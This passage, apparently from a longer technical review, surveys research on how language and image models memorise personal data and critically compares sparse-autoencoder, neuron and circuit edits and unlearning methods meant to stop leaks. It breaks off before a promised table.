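To measure what a language model associates with one person, Staufer built a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact, such as occupation and place of birth. The method fills a template with the true answer and then with 100 alternatives taken from other people. It adds up the model's error, −log *p*, over the tokens of each sentence, and compares the person's name with altered versions of it:

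score(v) = average error with altered names − error with the real name

Here *v* is the candidate answer. (The full formula also has a term for an unnamed person, but it cancels out at the setting Staufer used.) Suppose a person was born in Lyon. The sentence naming Lyon has an error of 9 with the real name and 12 with altered names, so it scores 3. The sentence naming Paris has errors of 7 and 7.5, so it scores 0.5. The model gives Paris a higher probability overall, but the person's name raises the probability of Lyon more. If the true answer has the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

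Staufer tested five facts about each of 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people, using 11 wordings per fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, the true answer came first 38.8% of the time for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 29.0% and 13.5%. If a fact counted as memorised when any wording succeeded, Llama's rate for well-known people rose to over 80%. That count seems closer to a person's real exposure, since one successful wording is enough to reveal a fact. But using 11 wordings also makes a lucky success more likely. If the model ranked 101 different answers at random, independently for each wording, the true one would come first at least once about 10% of the time.

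Some of these results may also be guesses based on the person's name. The five facts include gender, language and citizenship, and a name often gives clues to all three. The altered names are meant to correct for this, but scrambling "Jane Doe" into "Enaj Doe" may remove some of those clues.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, set a stricter standard. They asked 36 models about people, giving each person's name and a short description. A model counted as recognising a person only if it stated a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question. A score of 1 means that every model recognised the person. Invented people scored at most 0.02. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton scored 1.00, ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12. People credited as authors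 on a report about GPT-5 averaged 0.09.

Fame clearly matters in both studies, but neither tested private people. Staufer's lesser-known group all have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and even an Olympiad medallist has a public record. A low score is also weak evidence about whether a model has memorised a detail that it reproduces only in one context, such as the address that follows the newsletter's opening lines.

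### Whether individuals have features of their own

Some famous people seem to have their own features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for Margaret Thatcher, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, among others. These features respond to descriptions of the person as well as to the name.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends strongly on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An autoencoder had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. An autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of containing one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and the largest had about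 12 million.

If the same rule holds for people, an autoencoder is very unlikely to have a feature for the newsletter editor. Suppose the editor's name appears five times in a dataset the size of the Pile (383 billion tokens), or once in every 77 billion tokens. An autoencoder would then need over 6,000 times as many working features as the largest one had. Researchers could instead train an autoencoder on extra text about the editor, but they would need to know whom they were looking for, and in that case a probe would be simpler.

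A model can hold information for which the autoencoder has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. A model can also represent something through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together pick out New York City. The model might represent the editor only as a combination of features for newsletters, a hobby and a town, and ablating any of these would affect many other people.

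A single neuron can also control a model's recall of a famous person, although most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that responded strongly and consistently to prompts about the same person, place or other subject. They found one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Multiplying that neuron's output by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

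The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing a name in a question with "X" and activating the neuron for the missing name. For 109 questions that the model could answer normally, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which probably inflates the result.

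Suppressing the chosen neuron had the intended effect for 131 of 200 subjects, but for only 26 of the 48 classed as people, a group that includes Thor and King Arthur. The effects were weaker in other models. Some subjects also shared a neuron, as "Helen of Troy" and "Troy" did, so an edit aimed at a person could affect a city. All 200 subjects were popular, so the results don't show whether a little-known person has such a neuron.

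A different kind of feature indicates whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some features in Gemma 2 that respond to known basketball players, films, cities and songs, and others that respond to unknown ones. Steering the "unknown" feature upwards made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Steering the "known" feature upwards made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These features respond to many names, so they cannot be used to single out one person for deletion.

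They might still help an auditor screen a list of names, but the experiment left out the most relevant cases. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the names in between. A private person could easily be among those discarded if the model has memorised only their email address.

Nobody seems to have published an example of a feature for a private individual who appears in only a few training documents. Researchers could safely test whether such features form by inserting invented biographies into training text in varying numbers, as Wei and colleagues did. They could then compare how many copies it takes for a person to get a separate feature with how many it takes for the model to reveal the person's details. If revealing the details takes fewer copies, a search for features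 would miss people whom the model already exposes.

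## Whether a detected feature causes a language model to leak personal data

A feature that is active whenever a model writes an email address may only register that an address has begun, without helping the model recall it. Ablating such a feature would either leave the address's owner exposed or protect them by damaging the model's writing in general.

### Stopping email leaks with an autoencoder

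Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, tried to stop two language models from revealing email addresses. They took Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, and fine-tuned both (trained them further) on the Enron emails, a public archive of real messages that came out during a US investigation of the company. Their method has four steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** They collected 41,952 passages from the Pile, half of which contained an email address, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two halves apart. In Gemma 2, layer 9 did best.
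2. **Train a sparse autoencoder.** It had 65,536 features, of which at most 512 could be active for any one token.
3. **Rank the features.** They ran 1,538 Enron passages through the model and ranked the features by how strongly they responded from the start of the email address onwards. They assumed that the most active features were the most relevant.
4. **Edit the model as it runs.** They ablated the top features, or steered along a direction that separates text with addresses from text without. Each edit changed only the latest token's activation.

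To measure leakage, they combined 3,300 names with four wordings, such as "The email address of [name] is", which gave 13,200 prompts. A prompt counted as a leak if the model replied with the right address. Utility is the average accuracy on three sets of questions about general knowledge, science and everyday physics. The results for Gemma 2, in percent, include the same edits applied directly to the activation, without an autoencoder:

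| Edit | Leakage, with SAE | Utility, with SAE | Leakage, without | Utility, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15 | 58.52 | 5.15 | 58.77 |
| Ablate 100 | 3.72 | 58.54 | 4.58 | 58.10 |
| Ablate 1,000 | 0.03 | 58.25 | 2.83 | 58.07 |
| Ablate 2,000 | 0.01 | 58.05 | 0.01 | 55.40 |
| Steer, probe on top features (−300) | 0.00 | 58.19 | 0.03 | 58.07 |
| Steer, difference in means (−200) | 0.00 | 56.60 | 0.00 | 57.25 |

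Ablating 2,000 features cut the number of leaks from about 680 to one or two and lowered utility by less than half a point, which is an impressive practical result.

The evidence that the autoencoder made the difference is weaker. Gemma 2's activation at each layer has only 2,304 numbers, so ablating 2,000 of them without an autoencoder removes 87% of the activation, while ablating 2,000 autoencoder features removes only 3% of the features. A fairer comparison is between edits that stop about the same number of leaks. Steering with the probe on the top features, without an autoencoder, left 0.03% leakage and a utility of 58.07, almost the same as ablating 2,000 autoencoder features. Steering with the difference in means preserved more utility without the autoencoder than with it.

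The edit may also be less delicate than the 3% figure suggests. Only 512 features can be active at once, and the 2,000 chosen for the edit were the most active in email addresses. The edit may therefore remove much of the activation when the model writes an email address.

The tests covered only email addresses, and the models had recently trained on the archive that contained them. Results may differ for an address that appeared once among hundreds of billions of training tokens. Some of the apparent leaks may also have been guesses.

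A larger problem is that none of the utility questions requires the model to write an email address, so a model that could no longer write any address could keep the same score. The edit used features from one set of addresses but blocked thousands of others, so it probably acts on email addresses in general. That might suit a chatbot that should never give one out, but it wouldn't suit a developer who wants to block the editor's private address and keep the newsletter's public one.

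In one check, Frikha and colleagues replaced the activations at a layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, without ablating any features. Leakage stayed at 5.15% at layer 9 but fell to 3.27% at layer 20. They took this as support for choosing layer 9. It also shows that small, untargeted reconstruction errors can prevent more than a third of the leaks, which suggests that a leak can easily stop for reasons other than the removal of a particular feature.

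### Reading a word and writing it

The probe used to choose layer 9 tested whether a passage the model had read contained an address. Its accuracy was only slightly higher at layer 9 (94.7%) than at the worst layer (91.5%).

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that mainly track the input from features that mainly change the output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up sharply after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became.

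A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it could produce a fluent sentence that mentioned hair.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the model, which includes layer 9, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Arad and colleagues raised a standard steering score at one layer of a larger Gemma 2 model from 0.293 to 0.546 by discarding features with low output scores, but prompting the model instead scored 1.075.

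Ablating an early feature can change a model's output even if the feature has a low output score, because later layers build on what earlier ones compute. PrivacyScalpel's edits at layer 9 clearly changed what the model wrote. But while ranking features by their activity at that depth is a good way to find those that recognise addresses, it may not reliably find those that retrieve them.

### Earlier work on privacy neurons

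The idea of switching off the parts of a model that hold personal data is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), researchers looked for neurons that contribute to facts of one kind, such as people's birthplaces or occupations, and erased the 20 that turned up most often for each kind. The model then got worse at predicting those facts, while its predictions about other kinds of fact changed little.

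Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, applied the approach to private details and called the units they found "privacy neurons". They fine-tuned BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, on the Enron emails. They then scored each neuron with integrated gradients, the technique that DiffLens later used for images, and set the top 200 to zero. Their measure of risk for phone numbers was exposure:

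exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. For 20 memorised phone numbers, the edit lowered exposure from 15.54 to 9.78, so an attacker would need about 54 times as many guesses.

Wu and colleagues also included a control that later work often left out. When they zeroed 200 random neurons instead, exposure fell to 12.48. This random edit achieved 53% of the reduction in exposure that came from zeroing the selected neurons, although it multiplied the number of guesses needed by only about 8. The selection therefore mattered, but much of the apparent protection did not depend on it.

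The protection was also narrow. Exposure fell by 2.75 with "Contact me at", the phrase that preceded the numbers in training, but by only 0.20 with "You can call me at". In an attempt to protect 1,000 phone numbers at once, zeroing 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a switch for every neuron instead of scoring neurons one at a time. The training rewarded switch settings that made the model worse at predicting personal details, kept its other predictions intact and turned off few neurons. On the Enron data, turning off the chosen neurons reduced a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in predicting the tokens in personal details from 52% to 18%, and its accuracy on other text from 67% to 63%.

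Wu and colleagues found most privacy neurons in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, while Chen and colleagues found them spread almost evenly across all layers of a different model. The neurons may be located differently in the two models, or the search methods may be finding different things. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes benchmarks by Chang and colleagues in which removing the neurons linked to one memorised passage often disturbed other memorised passages too.

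This overlap was a reason to try editing features instead of neurons. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that editing features erased private information significantly better than existing methods that edit neurons. That comparison does not show how much of the effect a random edit would have produced.

### A random push of the same size

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison for autoencoder features in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on invented medical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then trained autoencoders at three layers in each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal data.

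For each combination, they listed features that were highly active near the personal detail. They kept the one that, when pushed down, most reduced the log-probability of the correct detail for ten invented patients. They then tested it on 50 other patients with nine prompt formats, including one in Korean and one in a computer data format. The edit was

a′ = a − 2zd

where *z* is the feature's score and *d* its direction. Subtracting *zd* once would ablate the feature, so this edit overshoots zero by the same amount again. The control replaced *d* with a random direction. It changed the same tokens, by the same distance, and averaged the results over three random draws.

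Lee and colleagues measured two effects. The first is the change in the average log-probability of the correct detail's tokens. The second is the change in a rank cost, which adds up log₂(rank) over those tokens. If a token drops from first to fourth among the model's candidates, the rank cost rises by 2. For each effect, they then calculated the selectivity:

selectivity = |effect of the chosen feature| / |effect of a random direction|

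A selectivity of 1 means that the feature did no more than a random push. To pass, a feature had to lower the log-probability by at least 0.3, raise the rank cost by at least 1, and have a selectivity of at least 5 on both measures. The only combination that passed was names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1. Names at layer 20 of Gemma 2 are a clear failure:

| Measure | Needed to pass | Llama 3.1, layer 16 | Gemma 2, layer 20 |
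|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen feature | −0.3 or lower | −1.060 | −2.805 |
| Log-probability, random direction | – | −0.001 | −7.524 |
| Selectivity | 5 or more | 1,995 | 0.37 |
| Rank cost, chosen feature | +1 or higher | +1.465 | +4.806 |
| Rank cost, random direction | – | +0.010 | +12.906 |
| Selectivity | 5 or more | 147 | 0.37 |

In Llama, pushing the chosen feature down cut the typical probability of each token in the name to about 35% of what it had been, while a random push did almost nothing. (Dividing the rounded figures in the table gives 1,060 instead of 1,995, because the random effect was really about 0.0005. With a divisor that small, the exact ratio means little.)

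The Gemma feature cut the typical probability to about 6% of its original value, but the random push cut it to about 0.05% and had the larger effect for all 50 patients. The feature lowered the log-probability by 0.37 times as much as the random push did (2.805 / 7.524).

The two edits also had very different side effects. The Llama edit changed accuracy by at most one point on three sets of 200 general and medical questions, while the Gemma edit lowered it by 14, 26 and 22.5 points. The Gemma edit seems to have made names less likely by making the model worse at nearly everything.

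Of the 36 combinations, 17 passed on log-probability alone and one met all the criteria. In eight of those 17, the random push reduced the log-probability by more than the chosen feature did. None of the nine combinations for email addresses, the only data that PrivacyScalpel covered, met all the criteria. The result doesn't depend much on the strict threshold of 5, since only three combinations pass when it is lowered to 2.

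One objection to using random directions is that they may move the activation to values it never normally takes, and so do unusual damage. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on four combinations with the directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder. All 20 lowered the log-probability more than the chosen Gemma feature did, but none lowered it nearly as much as the Llama feature that passed. A feature in layer 8 of Llama had lowered the log-probability 2.3 times as much as the random directions, but 14 of the 20 other features lowered it even more.

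That layer-8 feature had ranked first for all four types of data, and one layer in each of the other models showed the same collapse onto a single feature. The feature was about equally active for all four types, but suppressing it affected names more than twice as strongly as the other three. A ranking by activity does not show this difference in effect.

### How much of the effect passes through a feature

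Lee and colleagues also tried causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. They wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the personal detail. One contained the original detail and the other a replacement. They then calculated two quantities:

total effect = log-probability of the original detail in the original text − the same in the replaced text

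remaining effect = the first quantity again, but with one feature ablated in the original text

The share of the effect that passes through a feature is 1 − (effect remaining after ablation / total effect). For email addresses in Gemma 2, the total effect was 2.580. Ablating a candidate feature left an average of 2.504, so the feature carried about 3% of the effect. A random change of the same size left 2.574.

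This time they chose features by how active they were just before the personal detail, so that log-probability was not used both to select features and to test them. They examined 180 features on 50 pairs each, or 9,000 runs, and focused on the 150 features from combinations of model and data type that had a noticeable total effect. A feature counted as indistinguishable from random if its remaining effect was between half and twice that of the random change. Of the 150 features, 146 (97.3%) were indistinguishable.

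The rule is coarse, because a feature that carried 40% of the email effect in Gemma 2 would leave 1.548, and 1.548 / 2.574 is 0.60, which still counts as indistinguishable. The headline figure therefore shows only that hardly any single feature carried more than about half of the effect. The averages are better evidence because 3% is tiny.

Half of the 150 features also came from combinations where the total effect was negative, so the model showed no preference for the original detail that could be traced. Of the other 75 features, 71 (95%) were indistinguishable. The four exceptions all concerned names in Gemma 2, where ablating an average candidate reduced the effect from 0.609 to 0.408.

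### Does this undermine PrivacyScalpel?

The case against relying on a fall in leakage runs as follows:

1. Studies like PrivacyScalpel pick features that are active around personal data, or that lower its probability, and count a fall in leakage or log-probability as success.
2. A large enough change to a model's activations can produce such a fall in almost any direction.
3. So the fall alone doesn't show that the chosen features have a special role. They have to beat equally large changes elsewhere.
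4. When Lee and colleagues made that comparison, the chosen feature passed in one combination out of 36.
5. The usual tests therefore can't tell whether an edit has reached the mechanism behind a leak.

The second premise has good support. The Gemma result is an extreme example, the random neurons in DEPN are a milder one, and PrivacyScalpel's layer-20 check also supports it. The third premise follows from the second. Both methodological critics and defenders of autoencoders should accept the conclusion about the tests, because a random control takes little work to run.

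PrivacyScalpel's features may still have been better than random ones. Frikha and colleagues could reply that measured leakage fell almost to zero on thousands of prompts, and that someone whose address stays private has little reason to care about the mechanism. They could add that their edit lowered utility by less than half a point, whereas the failed Gemma edit lowered it by 14 points or more, so theirs can't have done the same kind of general damage.

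That reasonably answers the charge of general damage, but it doesn't rule out narrower damage that the utility questions would not reveal, such as an inability to write email addresses. It would help settle this to ablate 2,000 other features with the same total activity, and to ask the edited model to copy an address from the prompt. If the model can't copy it, the edit has blocked writing addresses rather than recalling them.

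Lee and colleagues did not test PrivacyScalpel. They changed one feature at a time, whereas PrivacyScalpel changed 2,000, and their autoencoders allowed 32 active features per token instead of 512. They tried only one autoencoder size relative to each model. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, the notes were synthetic, and they measured probabilities rather than successful extractions. If a leak depends on many features together, changing those features at once could stop it even if changing any one of them does not.

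The paper's conclusions overlook the fact that none of the test patients' names, IDs, phone numbers or email addresses appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers checked this to keep their data sets separate, but it left the models with no memorised details of these patients to suppress. The experiment measures whether an edit makes a model less likely to write a given detail, which is related to stopping a leak but not the same. Even the successful Llama feature probably helps the model write patients' names in general.

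The mediation study has a similar weakness. The two texts in each pair are identical up to the personal detail, so their log-probabilities can differ only once part of the detail is visible. The large total effect for email addresses, which Lee and colleagues treat as a sign of memorisation, could equally reflect how easy it is to finish an address after seeing its first half.

Log-probability still fails as a test, because the comparison with a random push is valid whether or not the model memorised the detail. It is still unclear whether features for memorised details would have done better. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with patients whose notes they had included in the fine-tuning data a known number of times.

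### Starting from the leak

Lee and colleagues recommend causal localisation, which starts from the leak and traces it back to the components that cause it. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ only in the personal detail, change one internal component at a time, and see which changes affect the answer. This identifies a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

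In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) had already tried this on six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and looked for circuits behind three types of data: names, locations, and race or nationality. For each type, they took 1,000 passages and copied each one, replacing the original detail with another of the same type, such as one first name with another. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to predicting the original detail. They kept the top 5% or 1% of connections for each type, then cut those shared by all three.

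Each model wrote 10,000 texts without a prompt. Leakage was measured by counting the details in these texts that matched the training data, excluding any the model had produced before fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of training details that leaked fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from about 9 to 10. An earlier method that edits neurons reduced the leaked share by only 1% to 3%.

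PrivacyScalpel's probe compared text that contains an address with text that doesn't, which is bound to favour features that recognise addresses. Comparing one name with another is the main advance here, because it cancels out whatever the two have in common. The remaining difference has more to do with which name the model recalls.

The circuits may also explain why edits aimed at one type of data often disturb another. Any two types shared 54% to 96% of their components, but only 23% to 50% of their connections. Cutting a connection can therefore be more selective than switching off a whole component, which interferes with several types of data at once.

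Hughes and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on identifiable connections. Their main results don't include a control that cuts the same number of randomly chosen connections, so the objection to PrivacyScalpel applies here too. They also kept only the connections that all three types share, which gave up some of the precision their comparison had gained. The edit targets personal details as a class rather than the details of any one person.

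For the newsletter editor, the useful experiment would compare the real address with another of the same form and look for components that change which one the model writes while keeping the output a valid address. Editing those components should then stop the model from producing the editor's address without affecting other people's addresses, and should do both better than a random edit of equal size. No one appears to have shown this for a private individual.

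## Suppressing memorised content versus removing it

Suppression stops a model from producing content that it may still hold, whereas removal changes the model so that nobody can recover the content from it. For example, an edit that reliably stopped a model from writing the newsletter editor's address might still leave the address in the model's parameters. PrivacyScalpel is a clear case of suppression, because it blocks email addresses only while extra software edits the activations. If someone runs the model without that software, it leaks email addresses again.

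Removing memorised content requires changing the model's parameters, but changing them does not guarantee removal. The survey *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they aim to remove content or suppress it. The best-known method that aims at removal is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to raise the model's error on the text it should forget. The survey describes experiments in which models edited this way still gave the "forgotten" answer to a shortened question, or recovered it after further training on other material, so gradient ascent may only suppress the content.

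### The model that never saw the data

The standard for removal is a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the documents to be forgotten. Write *D* for the full training data, *D*_f for those documents, *A* for the training procedure and *U* for the unlearning procedure. The ideal, as Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) put it in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, is

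U(A(D), D_f) = A(D without D_f)

Training involves chance, so the equals sign means that both sides produce the same models with the same probabilities. A looser version allows a small difference. For any set *T* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match.

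Let *T* be the set of models that write the editor's address when given the newsletter's opening lines. Suppose that 1% of retrained models do so because they guess the address from the editor's name. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models may do so. Removal therefore permits lucky guesses at about the rate found in models that never saw the newsletter. Unlearned models would also fail the test if they never wrote the address, because the swapped inequality doesn't allow a rate of zero when the rate among retrained models is 1%.

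Retraining meets this standard by definition, but it is slow. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, cite an estimate of 900 to 1,800 days on one A100, a data-centre processor, compared with about a minute and a half for unlearning. A company with 1,000 such processors could retrain in a day or two, but it would have to start again if another person made a removal request the following week.

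The company would also have to find every relevant document. Yamashita and colleagues count only documents that contain the person's name, and acknowledge that this can miss some. For example, the newsletter might refer to its editor only as "the editor".

An unlearning method that avoids retraining is difficult to check, because the obvious comparison is with a retrained model. Researchers often work on a small scale instead. They fine-tune a model on a few thousand documents, unlearn some of them, and then repeat the fine-tuning without those documents for comparison.

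Chu and colleagues instead use a stand-in for the retrained model. They measured how well code-writing models continue code they have never seen, and they treat a memorised secret as safe once the model continues it no better than that. Their method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent only to sensitive strings, such as email addresses and passwords, and is designed to preserve the code around them. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced memorisation of the targeted samples by 93.89%, kept 99% of the model's performance and took about 47 seconds per sample. The measure prompts the model with the text that came before each string in training, so a good score shows only that those prompts no longer recover the strings.

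### A broad concept or a single item

Erasing the concept "car" from an image generator should stop it from drawing any car. Erasing one memorised photograph of a car should stop it from copying that photograph but still let it draw other cars. The same distinction applies to images of people. A film star who objects to any generated likeness wants a concept erased, while a photographer who objects to copies of one portrait wants only that image erased.

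The newsletter editor could ask for either, since the address is an item and everything the model holds about the editor is a narrow concept, which may come from several documents. Too broad an edit would damage the model's knowledge of other people, and too narrow an edit would leave some of the editor's details behind.

### Switching off neurons tied to one image

In 2024 it looked as though a few neurons might be enough to erase a memorised image. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 captions from its training data that were known to trigger copying. Given such a caption, the model draws much the same picture whatever noise it starts from. Their method, NeMo, uses this as a warning sign:

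1. **Measure the copying.** NeMo runs the first denoising step from several different starting noises and compares the results with SSIM, the measure of image similarity used on the brain scans. An unusually high score means that the model is heading for the same picture each time.
2. **List candidate neurons.** For each neuron, it calculates z = (a − μ) / σ, where *a* is the neuron's activation for the memorised caption, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation for ordinary captions. A neuron that normally averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 6 if its activation rises to 1.0. NeMo switches off neurons that score above 5 or below −5, and lowers this threshold in steps of 0.25 until the copying stops. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer if necessary.
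3. **Discard false positives.** It switches the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then individually, and keeps on its list only those whose return brings back the copying.
4. **Switch off the rest.**

NeMo searches only the value layers, the part of cross-attention that carries the content of the prompt into the image. Most of the memorised images depended on a few neurons there, and some on just one. This is surprising, because one neuron computes a single number for each word of the caption, and a photograph contains far more information than that. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested that these neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. If so, switching the neurons off prevents the trigger but leaves the memorised image stored in the network.

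### The pictures were still there

Two years later, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), a team that included NeMo's two lead researchers, tested this in *Finding Dori*. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7 on SSCD, the copy detector described earlier. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of the memorised images from their original captions. After NeMo was applied, the share fell to 20%, but it was 99% under altered inputs, so NeMo had hidden the images without removing them.

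The researchers ran the same test on other methods. Wanda switches off individual parameters instead of whole neurons. ESD and Concept Ablation fine-tune a model to erase a broad concept, and SISS fine-tunes it to forget one image. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Share reproduced, original captions | Share reproduced, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
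| None | 0.98 | – |
| NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| ESD | – | 0.98 |
| Concept Ablation | – | 0.97 |
| SISS | – | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | – | 0.02 |

Wanda appeared to work perfectly on the original captions, so an auditor who tested only those would have concluded that the images were gone. The methods for erasing concepts had almost no effect here, which supports treating the removal of a concept and the removal of a memorised item as separate problems.

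To check whether the altered inputs had supplied the picture themselves, the researchers applied the same treatment to training images that the model had not memorised. The model reproduced none of them. Forcing it to draw an arbitrary picture took more than ten times as much alteration. The test therefore depends on the limit on alteration that the researchers chose, but the difference between memorised and other images is large enough that the exact limit hardly matters.

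### Is a memorised image stored in one place?

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that NeMo and Wanda fail because a memorised image isn't stored in a small set of parameters. They give three kinds of evidence:

- **Inputs.** They found 100 different inputs that all made the model reproduce the same image. These inputs were at least as far apart from one another as random ones.
- **Activations.** The 100 inputs produced activations that differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised images. In the layers that Wanda edits, the differences were slightly smaller.
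- **Parameters.** NeMo and Wanda chose different parameters depending on which of the inputs they analysed. For two inputs, the researchers divided the number of parameters chosen for both by the number chosen for either. The result was below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda. For NeMo it was above 0.8 in most layers, but about 0.6 in the first, where NeMo finds most of its neurons. NeMo's average also benefits from three layers in which it found no neurons at all, which the researchers count as perfect agreement.

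The evidence from activations is weaker than it looks for the layers that NeMo edits. Value layers calculate their activations directly from the text input, so different inputs must produce different activations there, wherever the image is stored. The researchers found a similar pattern across all the network's layers, which answers much of this objection. Their results are good evidence that no small set of trigger neurons is enough, but they don't show that every part of the network helps to store each image.

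Raising the share of parameters that Wanda switches off from 1% to 10% made the memorised images disappear, but it also made the model much worse at generating any image. Repeating NeMo on newly found inputs still didn't make it robust.

Their remedy adjusts every parameter. During fine-tuning, they pair the altered inputs with substitute pictures that resemble the memorised image in content and style without copying it. They mix in ordinary captioned pictures to protect the model's general ability. After five passes through this material, the model reproduced 2% of the memorised images, which came down to a single picture with many duplicates in the training data. Image quality improved slightly, with FID, a measure of distance from real pictures, falling from 14.44 to 13.61 (lower is better). The remedy failed when the researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation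 because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on.

The impressive figure of 0.02 comes from a test that used the same kind of altered input as the fine-tuning, so another kind might still bring back the images. The remedy also needs a list of the memorised images, which a developer may not have.

That need for a list also explains why the main experiments used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is the only image generator with a large public list of captions known to trigger copying. Newer models copy less because their developers have removed more duplicates from the training data. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with similar results. NeMo reduced the share of images reproduced from 1.00 to 0.06, but altered inputs brought it back to 1.00. After full fine-tuning, the share was 0.06 even with altered inputs. The images in both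 tests came from a general web collection, and the researchers chose them because the models copied them, not because they showed people.

### Lasting edits guided by features

For text models, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to decide what a lasting edit should change. They use the autoencoder only during training, and the edited model runs without it.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, start with two collections of text, one on the topic to forget and one on harmless related topics. They run both through the model and compare each feature in two ways:

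Δ = number of target tokens on which it is active − number of harmless tokens on which it is active

ρ = total activation on target text / total activation on harmless text

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator of ρ to avoid division by zero.) CRISP takes the features with the highest Δ and keeps those whose ρ is above a threshold. A feature that is active on 900 target tokens and 100 harmless ones has a Δ of 800. If its activations add up to 1,800 on the target text and 150 on the harmless text, its ρ is 12. A feature for commas might be active on thousands of tokens in both collections, but its Δ would be close to zero and its ρ close to 1.

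CRISP then fine-tunes the model with LoRA. The loss has three parts, which reduce the chosen features' activations on the target text, keep activations on the harmless text close to their original values, and keep the model's writing about the topic coherent. The developer can merge the LoRA weights into the model's parameters before releasing it, so users can't simply switch them off.

Yamashita and colleagues wanted models to forget people. They started from Ferrando and colleagues' features for known and unknown names. Instead of editing those features for every name, they changed the parameters so that one person's name activates the "unknown" features. The loss at each layer is

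loss = Σ max(z + c, 0) over "known" features + Σ max(−z + c, 0) over "unknown" features

Here *z* is a feature's score before the autoencoder sets negative scores to zero, and *c* is 1. A "known" feature with a score of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and adds nothing once its score falls to −1. An "unknown" feature with a score of −2 adds 3, and adds nothing once its score rises to 1. The loss can therefore reach zero, at which point training stops changing the model. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point and can wreck a model if it runs too long.

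The method tries to imitate a model retrained without the person's data. The researchers had no such model, so they used the original model's activations for invented names as a stand-in.

CRISP's main tests cover general topics, while Yamashita and colleagues used 100 real, well-known people from the RWKU benchmark as targets. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions about the target and about other things the model should remember.

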